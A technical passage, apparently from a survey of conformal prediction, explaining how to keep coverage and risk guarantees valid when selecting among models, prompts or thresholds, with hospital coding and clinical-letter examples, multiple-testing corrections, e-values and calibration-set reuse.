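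The models are already trained, so repeating the choice only requires ranking the scores again. If the possible answers form a finite list, such as billing codes, the user can go through them one by one. A numerical answer has infinitely many possible values, but a shortcut exists for the most common score.

Suppose the hospital wants to predict how many minutes a visit will last. The residual score is the absolute difference between an answer and the model's prediction, so each model's prediction set is its prediction plus or minus its threshold. Let k be the rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. If one new error is added to the n calibration errors, a model's new threshold lies between its original (k − 1)-th and k-th smallest errors. Let q be the smallest of the models' k-th smallest calibration errors, which is the threshold that uncorrected selection would use. A model remains a candidate if its (k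 − 1)-th smallest calibration error is below q.

If y lies within q of the prediction of some model in contention, adding y brings that model's threshold below q. The chosen model's threshold is then also below q, and so below its own k-th smallest calibration error. That can happen only if y's error under the chosen model is one of its k smallest, so y passes. If y lies further than q from the prediction of every model in contention, no threshold falls below q, so the original model is chosen again and y fails. Apart from ties, the final set is therefore a union of intervals, one around the prediction of each model in contention, each extending q to either side.

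This example has two models, nine calibration visits and a 10% target, so k = 9. Model A's two largest calibration errors are 10 and 6 minutes, and model B's are 12 and 7. For the new visit, A predicts 50 minutes and B predicts 65. Uncorrected selection picks A because its largest error is smaller, and returns 40 to 60 minutes. When the new visit is included, there are ten visits, and each model's threshold is its second-largest error. B's second-largest calibration error is below 10, so B could still be selected.

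| Trial answer | Error under A | Error under B | Threshold of A | Threshold of B | Chosen model | Keep the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 20 | 6 | 12 | A | Yes |
| 58 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | B | Yes |
| 70 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 7 | B | Yes |
| 76 | 26 | 11 | 10 | 11 | A | No |

The final set is the union of 40 to 60 and 55 to 75, which is 40 to 75 minutes. If B had predicted 80, the set would have been two separate intervals, 40 to 60 and 70 to 90. If B's second-largest error had been 11, B would have been excluded and the set would have been A's interval alone. The extra width depends on how much the predictions of nearly tied models differ. Liang and colleagues prove that it disappears in large samples if the class of models is not too complex and all nearly best models make similar predictions.

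The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, as the earlier example of independent, equally good candidates shows. With two candidates and nine visits, uncorrected selection has an average coverage of 85.3%. ModSel-CP keeps the losing model in contention on 53% of calibration sets, and the extra interval raises average coverage to exactly 90%. With 20 candidates and 1,000 cases, a losing model stays in contention on only about one calibration set in six. On the rest, ModSel-CP returns the same intervals as uncorrected selection, with an average error rate of nearly 12%. The overall average is 10% because the error rate on the remaining sixth is very low. A hospital that calibrates once in this setting will therefore usually get the same intervals as it would without the correction.

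Liang and colleagues also propose a leave-one-out version, which restores the symmetry differently. For each of the n + 1 cases, the user chooses a model using the other n cases and then scores the omitted case under that model. With residual scores, an answer y passes if its error is no larger than the k-th smallest of the n calibration errors computed this way. The model chosen without the new case is the original winner, so the error of y is always its distance from that model's prediction. In the example, this gives 40 to 62 minutes. The answer 62 has an error of 12 under A. It passes because B wins when the user omits the visit with B's largest error, and B's error on that visit is also 12.

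If there are no ties for first place, both versions give sets that contain the uncorrected set. Neither version's set is always narrower. The leave-one-out version is harder to compute because the user has to divide the range of answers into regions where none of the leave-one-out choices changes. Liang and colleagues recommend ModSel-CP for its simplicity.

The proof of ModSel-CP works for any selection rule that treats the n + 1 cases alike, including selection by accuracy. The shortcut works only for selection by set size or another measure that never falls as the threshold rises.

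### Randomising the choice for each new case

The best candidate may differ from case to case. For example, one prompt may give short lists for surgical notes and another for psychiatric ones. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) allows a different choice for each new input and makes the choice partly random to limit how much it weakens the guarantee.

Suppose each of K candidates has an error rate of at most α′. Before seeing the new case, the user fixes a probability bᵢ for each candidate i, and a factor c of at least 1. For the new case, the user may look at all K prediction sets and adjust the probabilities, but the probability pᵢ of choosing candidate i may not exceed c·bᵢ. The chance that the chosen set misses the truth is the expected value of the sum of pᵢ over the candidates that miss. Replacing each pᵢ by its cap gives

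error rate ≤ c · Σ bᵢ · P(candidate i misses) ≤ c · α′.

The user calibrates every candidate at α/c to end with an error rate of α. The paper writes c as e^η and also permits an allowance τ, shared among the candidates, which raises the error rate to α + τ. It calls such a choice stable, meaning that the selection probabilities stay close to fixed ones whatever the sets look like.

The MinSE (minimum stable expectation) rule makes the expected size of the chosen set as small as the caps allow. With no extra allowance, it gives the smallest set as much probability as its cap permits, then the next smallest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. With 20 candidates, equal bᵢ and c = 2, it picks one of the ten smallest sets at random, and each candidate must calibrate at 5% to meet a 10% target. With c = 20 it always picks the smallest set, and each candidate must calibrate at 0.5%,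 as under the α/K correction. With c = 1 it picks from all 20 at random, and each candidate calibrates at the full 10%. Unequal bᵢ help when the user already prefers one candidate. Suppose bᵢ is 80% for the usual prompt and 20% for an alternative. When the alternative's list is shorter, c = 1.25 lets it replace the usual prompt a quarter of the time, and both prompts calibrate at 8%.

The factor c can be unavoidable. Suppose that for every case one of 20 candidates, drawn at random, returns an empty list and the others return every code. Each candidate fails on 5% of cases. MinSE with c = 2 and equal bᵢ picks the empty list 10% of the time, so the error rate is exactly c·α′. Selection is more useful when the candidates have complementary strengths. In a small example in the paper, one model is accurate for positive inputs and the other for negative ones. Selection requires a stricter target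 for each model, but at the same guaranteed coverage, either model alone still produces sets about 30% wider on average than the selected sets.

Hegazy and colleagues also offer an adaptive version, which picks the best mix of c and τ for each new case. Their proof treats c and τ as constants, but in this version both depend on the sets, so the stated guarantee can fail. In the example with the empty lists, suppose that the target error rate is 10%, bᵢ is 50% for one candidate, and the other nineteen split the rest evenly. The adaptive rule always picks the first candidate's list when it is empty, and picks any other candidate's empty list 7.6% of the time, which gives an error rate of 12.3%. A user can avoid this by fixing c and τ in advance.

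With fixed c and τ, the method needs only that each candidate's set is valid on average, however strongly the sets depend on one another. If the candidates' guarantees hold within each patient group, the guarantee after selection does too, with the same factor. A drawback is that two runs on the same note may produce different shortlists.

### Recalibrating by effective ranks

The factor c protects against the worst possible dependence between choice and failure. For split conformal prediction, Hegazy and colleagues propose to remove this factor by calibrating again after the choice. A selection rule picks a candidate from the input alone, possibly with some randomness. The user applies the rule to every calibration case and ranks that case's score among all n calibration scores of the candidate picked for it, which gives what they call the effective rank. Let r be the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th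 smallest effective rank. For a new input, the user applies the same rule and takes the r-th smallest calibration score of the picked candidate as the threshold. Because the method compares ranks, the candidates' scores can be on different scales, such as 0 to 1 and 0 to 50.

The selection rule must be independent of the calibration cases, given the input. It therefore cannot use set sizes computed from the calibration thresholds, because those thresholds depend on every calibration case. Hegazy and colleagues set aside auxiliary cases, compute provisional thresholds from them, and choose by comparing the resulting set sizes. This is in effect sample splitting again, except that the choice can vary from case to case.

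Their theorem bounds the average error rate by α, which is slightly too strong. The proof leaves out the fact that adding the new case can raise the ranks of the calibration cases by one. Suppose half the visits are by adults and half by children. The rule sends adults to prompt A, which scores every adult visit higher than any child's, and children to prompt B, which does the opposite. With nine calibration visits and a 10% target, r is 9. A new adult visit fails if it scores above all the adult calibration visits, of which there are only four or five on average, and the same holds for children. The error rate is therefore 20%.

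In general the shortfall is at most K/(n + 1), which is negligible for a short list and 1,000 cases unless the target is very low. The user can remove it by ranking each score among the auxiliary cases instead. The rule and the ranking then form a single score function that does not depend on the calibration set, so the ordinary rank proof applies.

### Stability when the loss is not monotone

Angelopoulos defines stability differently, as how much one case can affect the choice. Conformal risk control works for monotone losses because leaving out one case doesn't increase the loss on that case. For other losses, the 2026 extension measures how much the loss increases and lowers the target by that amount.

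β-stability is defined by comparing two average losses over the n calibration cases and the new case. For the first, each case is left out in turn, the developer's selection rule is applied to the other n, and the loss is measured on the omitted case. For the second, a reference rule, which may be the same rule, is applied to all n + 1 cases, and its loss is measured on them. The developer's rule is β-stable if the first average exceeds the second by at most β in expectation. By the theorem, if the developer's rule is β-stable and the reference rule's expected loss is at most α − β, the developer's rule has an expected loss of at most α on the new case. This follows because the cases are exchangeable, so the expected loss on the new case equals the expected average over omitted cases, which is at most β above the reference rule's expected loss.

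The theorem also covers unordered lists of prompts. Suppose two prompts fail equally often, with 10% of visits where only the first fails and 10% where only the second fails, and the hospital keeps the one with fewer failures. Omitting a visit can change the choice only if the two totals are within one failure of each other. By a normal approximation, β is then about 1.8 percentage points with 100 visits and 0.6 with 1,000. With 100 visits and a 10% target, the hospital would need a rule that keeps the chosen prompt's measured failure rate at or below 8.2%, for instance by leaving the work to human coders when neither prompt meets that limit. Omitting a visit could then also change whether the work goes to human coders, and β has to include that effect.

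Penalised fitting of continuous parameters can be much more stable than choosing from a finite grid. If the developer minimises a convex loss plus a quadratic penalty with weight w, β is at most 2·E[ρ²]/(w(n + 1)), where ρ bounds how fast the loss on a case can change with the parameters. A heavier penalty therefore reduces the correction but may also make the fitted system worse.

The value of β depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so Angelopoulos estimates it with the bootstrap, which resamples the calibration cases with replacement and averages the leave-one-out differences over the resampled data sets. He leaves proving that the guarantee still holds with this estimate to future work. Without that proof, the corrected rule has a proven guarantee only where a mathematical bound on β is available.

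### Early stopping, a late choice of target, and voting

Neural-network training often uses early stopping, which saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the copy with the lowest loss on held-out cases. If the same held-out cases then set the threshold, the choice of copy introduces selection bias. Ziyi Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023) add the new case to the held-out cases with each provisional answer before choosing the copy, which Liang and colleagues describe as an earlier use of the same idea. With squared error, the answer y adds (y − prediction)² to each copy's total loss, so the difference between two copies' totals is linear in y. The possible answers therefore fall into at most as many intervals as there are copies, with a single copy having the lowest loss throughout each interval, and the user only has to calibrate once per interval.

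Users may also choose the target after seeing the results. A hospital that starts with a 5% target may find the shortlists too long and switch to 20%, but the usual guarantee assumes that the hospital fixed the target in advance. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) gives a high-probability guarantee for all targets at once. The method builds a confidence band around the distribution of the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true coverage is at least the band's lower edge at every threshold simultaneously. For any target α, the user takes a threshold at which the lower edge is at least 1 − α.

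The simplest band lies √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) below the measured coverage at every threshold. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, this gap is 3.9 percentage points, so the threshold is the 839th smallest score for a 20% target and the 989th for a 5% target. With 100 cases, the gap is 12.2 points, which rules out any target below 12.2%. The band requires independent cases and a score function fixed in advance. To choose the score function from a list of K as well, the user can replace δ with δ/K.

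A user can also combine the K candidates' sets instead of choosing one. In a majority vote, an answer stays in the final set if at least half of the K sets contain it. Liang and colleagues cite a proof by Gasparin and Ramdas that if each set has coverage of at least 1 − α, the vote has coverage of at least 1 − 2α. The vote fails only if more than half the sets omit the true answer. The expected share of sets that omit it is at most α, so by Markov's inequality the probability that more than half do is at most 2α.

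The factor of two is nearly exact in the worst case. If 19 candidates each miss 10% of the time, always in groups of ten, the vote fails on 19% of cases. If they miss independently, it fails on about four cases in a million. A user who doesn't know how the candidates' misses are related has to calibrate each candidate at α/2 to guarantee an error rate of at most α. Hegazy and colleagues apply the same argument to remove the randomness from their method. They use the selection probabilities as voting weights, which doubles the bound on the error rate.

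### Comparing the methods

The table assumes that each list of K candidates is final before anyone consults the calibration data, except under sample splitting.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost in data or set size | Computing cost | Selection rules allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | Either kind | Fewer cases for choosing and for calibrating | One calibration after the choice | Any rule that ignores the calibrating part |
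| Target of α/K | Average | Longer sets; at least K/α − 1 cases | K calibrations | Any rule, even a different choice for each case |
| Confidence of 1 − δ/K | High-probability | Longer sets; cost grows slowly with K | K calibrations | Any choice of one candidate for all new cases |
| Target lowered by the uniform bound | Average | Often extremely wide sets | K calibrations | Any choice of one candidate for all new cases |
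| ModSel-CP | Average | Wider sets when nearly tied models disagree | A new choice for each possible answer, with a shortcut for choices by set size | Any rule that treats the n + 1 cases alike |
| Leave-one-out ModSel-CP | Average | Some extra width | n + 1 choices for each possible answer | Choice by set size |
| Capped random choice | Average | Target stricter by the factor c | K sets for each new case | Any rule that respects the caps |
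| Effective ranks | Average, to within K/(n + 1) | Auxiliary cases for the choice | K sets of ranks | Any rule independent of the calibration cases |
| Leave-one-out stability | Average | Target lower by β | Repeated selection if the user estimates β | Rules with a proven bound on β |
| Confidence band | High-probability, for all targets | Higher thresholds | One calibration | Any choice of target, with a fixed score function |
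| Majority vote | Average, with error up to 2α | Target of α/2 for each candidate | K sets for each new case | None; the vote replaces the choice |

A hospital that calibrates once and then deploys one system needs the high-probability guarantee. If it is choosing from a short, final list of prompts, it may do better without splitting its data. Suppose it has 100 independent visits, a 10% target and 90% confidence. An equal split leaves 50 visits for calibration and puts the threshold at the 49th smallest score. Using all 100 visits, with the confidence level adjusted for two prompts, puts it at the 96th smallest, so the system outputs shorter lists. With 20 prompts the threshold is the 98th smallest score, which is about as strict as with splitting, and the only remaining advantage of not splitting is that all 100 visits can inform the choice of prompt. If the developer expects to revise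 the prompts after reading the failures, the list of prompts is not final, and only splitting still works of these two methods.

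## Testing a fixed list of thresholds, settings or prompts

Some systems have no threshold to recalibrate. If a language model drafts letters to patients, for example, the hospital can only measure how often a prompt produces letters with a wrong drug dose and decide whether to use that prompt. Other systems have several interacting thresholds, so the conformal risk control rule, which needs a single ordered setting, does not apply. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for both situations. The method treats each prompt, threshold or combination of settings as a finished system and tests whether that system's risk meets the target.

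### Certifying a set of candidates

Learn-then-test has four steps.

1. Write down the K candidates before consulting the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, take the hypothesis that its risk is above α, and compute a p-value from the calibration set.
3. Certify the candidates whose p-values are low enough, after a correction for the number of tests.
4. Deploy any certified candidate. If there is none, deploy nothing, or fall back on a system already known to be safe.

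A p-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that a valid p-value is u or less is at most u, for any u between 0 and 1. When the hypothesis is that a candidate is unacceptable, a p-value of 0.01 means that such a candidate would look at least this good on at most 1% of calibration sets.

The correction in the third step limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of certifying at least one unacceptable candidate, to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified candidate therefore meets the target, so the developer can choose among them in any way. The hospital may pick the cheapest certified prompt, or the one with the highest accuracy on the same calibration cases. The guarantee covers only the tested risk, however. If the hospital picks a prompt for its accuracy on those cases, that figure is still an optimistic estimate, because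 it was used to make the choice.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, compared learn-then-test with choosing the lowest calibration error. They used twelve versions of an image classifier, a 20% target and δ = 20%. The classifier with the lowest calibration error exceeded the target in 53% of runs, and the one selected by learn-then-test did so in 3%. When learn-then-test certified more than one classifier, they chose the one with the lowest calibration error. The classifier with the lowest calibration error overall also has the smallest p-value, so it is certified whenever any classifier is, and both methods then choose it. The improvement must therefore come from runs in which learn-then-test certified nothing. For a developer who wants the lowest-risk candidate, learn-then-test guards against deploying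 it on weak evidence but does not find a better one.

Controlling the false discovery rate, a weaker criterion, limits the average share of unacceptable candidates in the certified set. This allows larger certified sets but does not protect a developer who deploys one member. Suppose a procedure always certifies 20 prompts, of which only the shortest is unacceptable. The false discovery rate is 5%, but a developer who deploys the shortest certified prompt always deploys the unacceptable one. In an example with 100 prompts, Farzaneh and Simeone control the false discovery rate and then deploy the shortest certified prompt, so the high-probability guarantee does not cover the prompt they deploy.

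### The exact binomial test

If each loss is 0 or 1 and the cases are independent, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. For a candidate with k failures in n cases, the p-value is

P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

the probability that a system with a risk of exactly α would fail k times or fewer. A system with a higher risk would do so less often, so the p-value is valid for every unacceptable candidate.

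With 100 visits and a 10% target, the p-value is 11.7% for six failures, 5.8% for five, 2.4% for four, 0.8% for three and 0.2% for two. At δ = 10%, a single prompt passes if it fails on at most five visits. In the first section, the same calculation set the threshold at the 95th smallest score, which leaves five calibration visits above it.

Losses that take values between 0 and 1 need a different test. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the p-value exp(−2n(α − r)²) for an average loss r below α. This test is much weaker than the exact binomial test when the target is small. With 100 visits and a 10% target, its p-value is 13.5% even for a prompt that never fails, so it cannot certify any prompt at δ = 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which equals (1 − α)ⁿ when the total loss is zero, as does the p-value from the exact binomial test.

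*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to a system that shows clinicians which sentences of a medical record an AI summary may have wrongly left out. The loss is the share of true omissions that the system fails to show. With a 15% target and δ = 5%, the bound requires at least 19 calibration documents, because 0.85^18 is still above 5% and 0.85^19 is below it.

### Three ways to correct for the number of tests

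The Bonferroni correction certifies a candidate if its p-value is at most δ/K. As with the calibrated thresholds in the previous section, the candidates' chances of being wrongly certified then add up to at most δ. This holds however their failures are related, which matters because all the prompts are tested on the same calibration cases. With 20 prompts, 100 visits, a 10% target and δ = 10%, the cut-off is 0.5%, so a prompt is certified only if it fails on at most two visits.

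Holm's 1979 procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. To see why this is valid, suppose m candidates are unacceptable. With probability at least 1 − δ, all their p-values are above δ/m. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least m candidates remain, so the cut-off is at most δ/m and the procedure stops without accepting any unacceptable candidate.

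Holm's procedure certifies every candidate that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. But if Bonferroni certifies nothing, neither does Holm, because both compare the smallest p-value with δ/K. The extra candidates also tend to pass only after several others have. In the example with 20 prompts, a prompt with three failures passes only after eight others have passed.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ by K. The developer puts the candidates in order, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first that fails. An unacceptable candidate can be certified only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes, because otherwise testing stops there. That candidate passes with probability at most δ, however long the list is.

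The proof requires the developer to set the order without using the calibration data. Otherwise, the first unacceptable candidate in the order could be one that performed well on those data by chance. The developer can base the order on past experience, prompt length or results on separate cases. The guarantee still holds if the order is bad, but the test may miss good candidates, because one poor candidate in second place prevents all later ones from being tested.

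Thresholds often have a natural order, from cautious to permissive. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, scans 200 confidence thresholds for language model outputs, from the strictest down, and deploys the last one that passes before the first failure. The proof does not assume that risk rises steadily as the threshold falls.

Bedi and colleagues use two thresholds, one for how important a sentence is and one for how likely the summary is to have left it out. They test 441 pairs of thresholds in order of their sum, so that the pairs that show clinicians the most sentences come first. They then deploy the certified pair that gives clinicians the fewest sentences to read. On five data sets, the average omission risk was between 2.0% and 10.4%, below the 15% target.

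If the developer does not know where on a scale the good settings lie, they can start testing at several points and divide δ among them. More generally, the developer can give each candidate its own share of δ and, once a candidate is certified, pass its share on to others in proportions fixed in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this method for an image classifier with two thresholds, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for the prediction sets. With δ = 10%, the procedure violated the targets in 10% of runs, so it used almost all of the permitted error.

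### When violations must be rare

Suppose the hospital will accept a wrong dose in at most 1% of letters and wants 95% confidence, so α = 1% and δ = 5%. A prompt with no violations in n independent cases has a p-value of 0.99ⁿ. If only one prompt is tested, it needs 299 cases with no violations to bring the p-value below 5%. With 100 prompts, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.05%, which takes 757 cases with no violations.

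Without a correction, the hospital would test all 100 prompts on 299 cases and accept any with no violations. If every prompt had a true violation rate of 1%, right at the limit, each would pass with probability 4.95%. If the prompts failed independently, the probability that at least one passed would be about 99%. At a true rate of 1.5%, that probability would still be 67%. If all the prompts instead failed on exactly the same cases, testing 100 would be no riskier than testing one.

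The table shows how the required number of cases grows under Bonferroni. The third column gives the chance that a good prompt, with a true violation rate of 0.1%, has no violations in that many cases.

| Prompts on the list | Cases needed with no violations | Chance that a good prompt has none | Cases needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 74% | 473 |
| 10 | 528 | 59% | 740 |
| 100 | 757 | 47% | 996 |
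| 1,000 | 986 | 37% | 1,245 |

Making the list ten times as long requires only about 229 more cases, all without violations. The bigger problem is that a prompt whose violation rate is a tenth of the limit often fails the test. Fixed-sequence testing avoids many of these failures. With 757 cases, it allows each prompt two violations instead of none, so such a prompt passes with probability 96% rather than 47% if it is tested first.

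The choice of test can affect the number of cases needed more than the length of the list does. For the hospital, testing a single prompt requires at least 299 clean cases with the exact binomial test and 14,979 with Hoeffding's inequality. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, remove uncertain parts of AI-written programs and certify that what remains can be completed into a correct program. They multiply the binomial p-value by e, about 2.72. The exact binomial test doesn't need this factor when losses are 0 or 1, and adding it would raise the hospital's minimum from 299 to 398 cases.

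### Shortening the list on separate data

A hospital with many prompts can use some of its cases to discard the weak ones and the other cases to test the prompts it keeps. Only the prompts it keeps count towards K, because the hospital chose them before looking at the test cases.

Suppose a team has 757 cases and 100 prompts that fail independently. One prompt has a true violation rate of 0.1%, and the other 99 have a rate of 3%. If the team tests every prompt on all the cases with a Bonferroni correction, it certifies the good prompt 47% of the time. It can instead use 284 cases to pick the prompt with the fewest violations, then test only that prompt on the other 473 at the same δ, certifying it if there is at most one violation. The team then picks the good prompt about 96% of the time and, having picked it, certifies it 92% of the time, so it succeeds about 88% of the time overall.

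Pruning helps less when good prompts are common. If 20 of the 100 prompts had a violation rate of 0.1% and failed independently, at least one would almost certainly have no violations in 757 cases, and Bonferroni would certify it. But prompts that share most of their wording also fail on mostly the same cases, so 20 good variants may give the hospital only a few independent chances to certify one.

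The hospital can also use the discarded cases to put the survivors in order. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose a sequence of settings on one part of the data and run fixed-sequence testing on the other. This lets the hospital keep several survivors without dividing δ among them. But if the first survivor fails, the hospital cannot test the second.

### Several requirements and Pareto testing

A hospital may require that at most 1% of letters contain a wrong dose and at most 5% omit a follow-up appointment. A prompt that exceeds either limit is unacceptable. The developer computes one p-value per requirement and uses the largest as the prompt's p-value. If the prompt exceeds the dose limit, for example, the largest p-value can be small only if the dose p-value is also small, and the dose test already limits the chance of that. The developer therefore does not have to divide δ among the requirements,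 although even a good prompt must pass every test to be accepted.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced Pareto testing in 2023 for cases where the settings on a list must meet several requirements and there are further goals, such as low cost. As Farzaneh and Simeone describe it, the developer splits the calibration data into two parts and proceeds as follows.

1. On the first part, estimate every risk and cost for every candidate.
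2. Discard any candidate that another one matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. The rest form the estimated Pareto frontier.
3. Compute each remaining candidate's largest p-value on the first part, and order the candidates from the smallest of these values to the largest.
4. Run fixed-sequence testing in that order on the second part, again using the largest p-value for each candidate.
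5. Among the certified candidates, deploy the one that does best on the remaining goals.

If the first part is small, the estimated frontier may be wrong, and the developer may therefore miss a good candidate. This does not affect the guarantee, which depends only on the second part.

Farzaneh and Simeone compared Pareto testing with learn-then-test on a wireless network with limits on the average delay of two kinds of traffic. When learn-then-test controlled only the first delay, the second exceeded its limit in 83% of runs. When it controlled only the second, the first exceeded its limit in 87%. Pareto testing controlled both. These results show that both limits need testing. They don't show how much the Pareto frontier helps, because ordinary learn-then-test can also control both delays by using the larger of the two p-values.

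### Cases that arrive one at a time

The tests so far assume that the hospital fixes the number of cases in advance. Suppose instead that it tests one prompt after 299 cases, requiring no violations. If the prompt fails, the hospital continues to 473 cases and allows one violation, and if necessary to 628 cases and two violations. Each of these tests alone has an error probability of at most 5%. But a prompt with a true violation rate of 1% passes at least one of them with probability 9.3%, and further tests on more cases would raise this probability.

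E-values allow the hospital to look after every case. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so a large e-value is evidence that the candidate is acceptable. To build one case by case, start with a value of 1 and multiply it after each case by

1 + μ(α − loss),

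where μ is a number between 0 and 1/(1 − α) that the developer sets before seeing the case. One can think of this as a bet against the hypothesis that the prompt is unacceptable. The bettor's wealth rises slightly after each clean case and falls sharply after a violation. If the risk is above α, the wealth shrinks on average, and Ville's inequality says that it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The hospital can therefore stop and certify the prompt as soon as its wealth reaches 1/δ.

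For the 1% target and δ = 5%, the wealth has to reach 20. With μ = 0.9, each clean case multiplies it by 1.009 and each violation by 0.109. A prompt passes after 335 cases if all are clean, or 583 if there is one violation along the way. The fixed-size test needs 299 and 473 cases, respectively. The largest permitted μ would also need only 299 clean cases, but one violation would permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

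Adaptive learn-then-test, which Zecchin and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps one such wealth for each candidate on a fixed list. In each round, the developer uses the results so far to choose which candidates to test, then draws fresh cases. Under one rule, the developer usually tests the uncertified candidate with the most wealth and occasionally picks one at random. With the Bonferroni correction, a candidate passes when its wealth reaches K/δ, or 2,000 for 100 prompts, which takes 849 clean cases at μ = 0.9. The guarantee holds for any rule the developer uses to choose the next candidate or to stop.

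Adaptive testing can save many evaluations when each one takes a lot of time or computation. Farzaneh and Simeone tested it on 20 settings of a wireless scheduler, with one simulated episode per round. With a Bonferroni correction and a setting chosen at random in a quarter of the rounds, adaptive testing took about 335 rounds to find half as many acceptable settings as purely random testing found in 2,000 rounds.

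Betting tests can also help with a fixed batch of data. Across Kotte's 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, a betting test certified 80 at strict targets, while Hoeffding's inequality certified 51.

### What voids the certificate

Each procedure fixes the hypotheses, and the rule for testing them, before the results are known. The following changes can break the guarantee:

- Reordering a fixed sequence. A developer who sorts the prompts by their calibration failures puts the luckiest first, which amounts to testing the whole list without a correction. Skipping a failed candidate and continuing down the list has a similar effect.
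- Moving α. In a fixed sequence, the first unacceptable candidate may be a different one for each target, so trying several targets gives several candidates a chance to pass by luck. Holm's procedure has the same problem. Bonferroni with the exact binomial test is an exception, because it amounts to computing an upper confidence limit for every candidate at once, and these limits hold together whatever target the developer then chooses.
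- Testing again after a failure. If a prompt with a true rate of 1% gets ten attempts, each on 299 fresh cases, it passes at least once with probability 40%. The developer can plan for repeats by giving each attempt a share of δ, or by using e-values from the start.
- Changing the certified system. Bedi and colleagues point out that a developer who calibrates the importance threshold alone, and then adds the second threshold, may hide true omissions that the calibrated system would have shown. The certificate covers only the exact combination that passed.
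- Adding candidates after seeing the results. If none of 100 prompts passes and the developer tests 100 more at the same cut-off, the family-wise error rate can reach 2δ. Reserving half of δ for a second list solves this if the developer writes the new prompts without consulting the calibration results. It does not help with prompts rewritten in response to those results, because the p-value of such a prompt is no longer valid on the same cases.

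## Reusing one calibration set after updates and feedback

A hospital that calibrates once and then applies the threshold to thousands of visits relies on the same calibration set for all of them. This reuse does no harm in itself, because the system does not change and its error rate therefore stays the same however many visits it handles. However, the average guarantee does not establish whether this particular system meets the target. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2025) addresses that question with a high-probability guarantee.

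They calibrated an image classifier on 5,000 photographs, for which the score of the correct label averaged 0.158. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is at most 0.178 with 98% confidence. By Markov's inequality, the correct label then scores 0.178/0.2 = 0.89 or more on at most 20% of new photographs. Prediction sets that include every label scoring below 0.89 therefore miss the correct label at most 20% of the time. This bound is loose, since the classifier's best guess alone was right on 86% of test images. An exact binomial calculation gives the same guarantee with a lower threshold, about the 4,060th smallest of the calibration scores.

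The trouble starts when calibration results affect what the developer does next. Four practices of this kind weaken the guarantee in different ways:

- Redrawing: the developer calibrates on several fresh sets and keeps the most favourable result.
- Repairing: the developer looks at the calibration results, rewrites the prompt or model, and recalibrates on the same cases.
- Checking as data arrive: the developer recalibrates on a growing set and stops when the result looks good.
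- Sharing: the developer uses one set to calibrate several steps of a pipeline.

### Redrawing the calibration set

Keeping the lowest of M thresholds reduces average coverage by about a(M) standard deviations, just as choosing among M equally good score functions does. A developer with M calibration sets should pool them, because a single threshold computed from all the cases is valid and varies less. But pooling does not help a regulator who sees only the final threshold, or two hospitals that calibrate the same model separately. For such cases, Papamichalis and colleagues propose replicable calibration, so that most redraws of the calibration data give exactly the same threshold.

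1. Before anyone draws data, the parties fix the score function, a grid spacing w, and a random offset between 0 and w.
2. Each party computes the usual threshold from its own calibration set.
3. Each party rounds its threshold up to the next grid point. The grid points are w apart, and the offset sets where they start.

Rounding the threshold up never shrinks a prediction set, so the average guarantee still holds. Two parties get different systems only if a grid point falls between their thresholds. Because the grid's offset is random, the probability of this is the distance between the thresholds divided by the grid spacing w, if that distance is smaller than w. With 25,000 cases and a 10% target, two thresholds differ on average by 0.21 percentage points of coverage. A spacing of 2.1 points therefore makes the probability of disagreement, ρ, about 10%. Rounding up adds about half a spacing,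 or 1.1 points, to average coverage.

If a developer redraws the set M times, each later redraw gives a different result from the first with probability at most ρ. The probability that any of them differs is therefore at most (M − 1)ρ, and selection can lower the average coverage guarantee by at most that much. With 20 redraws and ρ = 1%, the bound is 19%. The actual probability is much lower, because the results differ only if a grid point falls between the lowest and highest of the 20 thresholds. That range is on average about 3.3 times the distance between the thresholds from two redraws, so the probability is about 3.3%. In a test with these settings, more than one system appeared in 1.3% of trials, and selection left the coverage unchanged to three decimal places. The parties must keep the same offset throughout, because a developer who could redraw it would again have many thresholds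 to choose from.

The method needs a lot of data. To be sure of keeping the coverage within ε of the target, the parties each need about

32κ² · α(1 − α)/(ε²ρ²)

cases, where κ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest density of scores near the threshold. With a 10% target, ρ = 10%, κ = 1 and ε = 2 percentage points, that is 720,000 cases. The formula is conservative: for ε = 4 points it gives 180,000, while simulations suggested about 36,000. But halving ε or ρ quadruples the requirement, and Papamichalis and colleagues prove that no threshold rule can avoid this growth if it has to work for every continuous distribution.

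They tested the method with ρ = 10% on photographs from ImageNet, a large image benchmark. In 87% of pairs, both parties got the same system, and the prediction sets grew by 17%. With ordinary calibration, the parties' sets agreed on 65% of images. They also tested four language models, whose prediction sets list possible next tokens (words or parts of words), with 5,000 calibration cases. The systems were identical in 89% to 96% of pairs, compared with at most 4% with ordinary calibration. The sets grew by 55% to 59% for three of the models. For the fourth, Qwen2.5, they grew from 97 tokens to 1,165 because a single grid step added about a thousand rare tokens.

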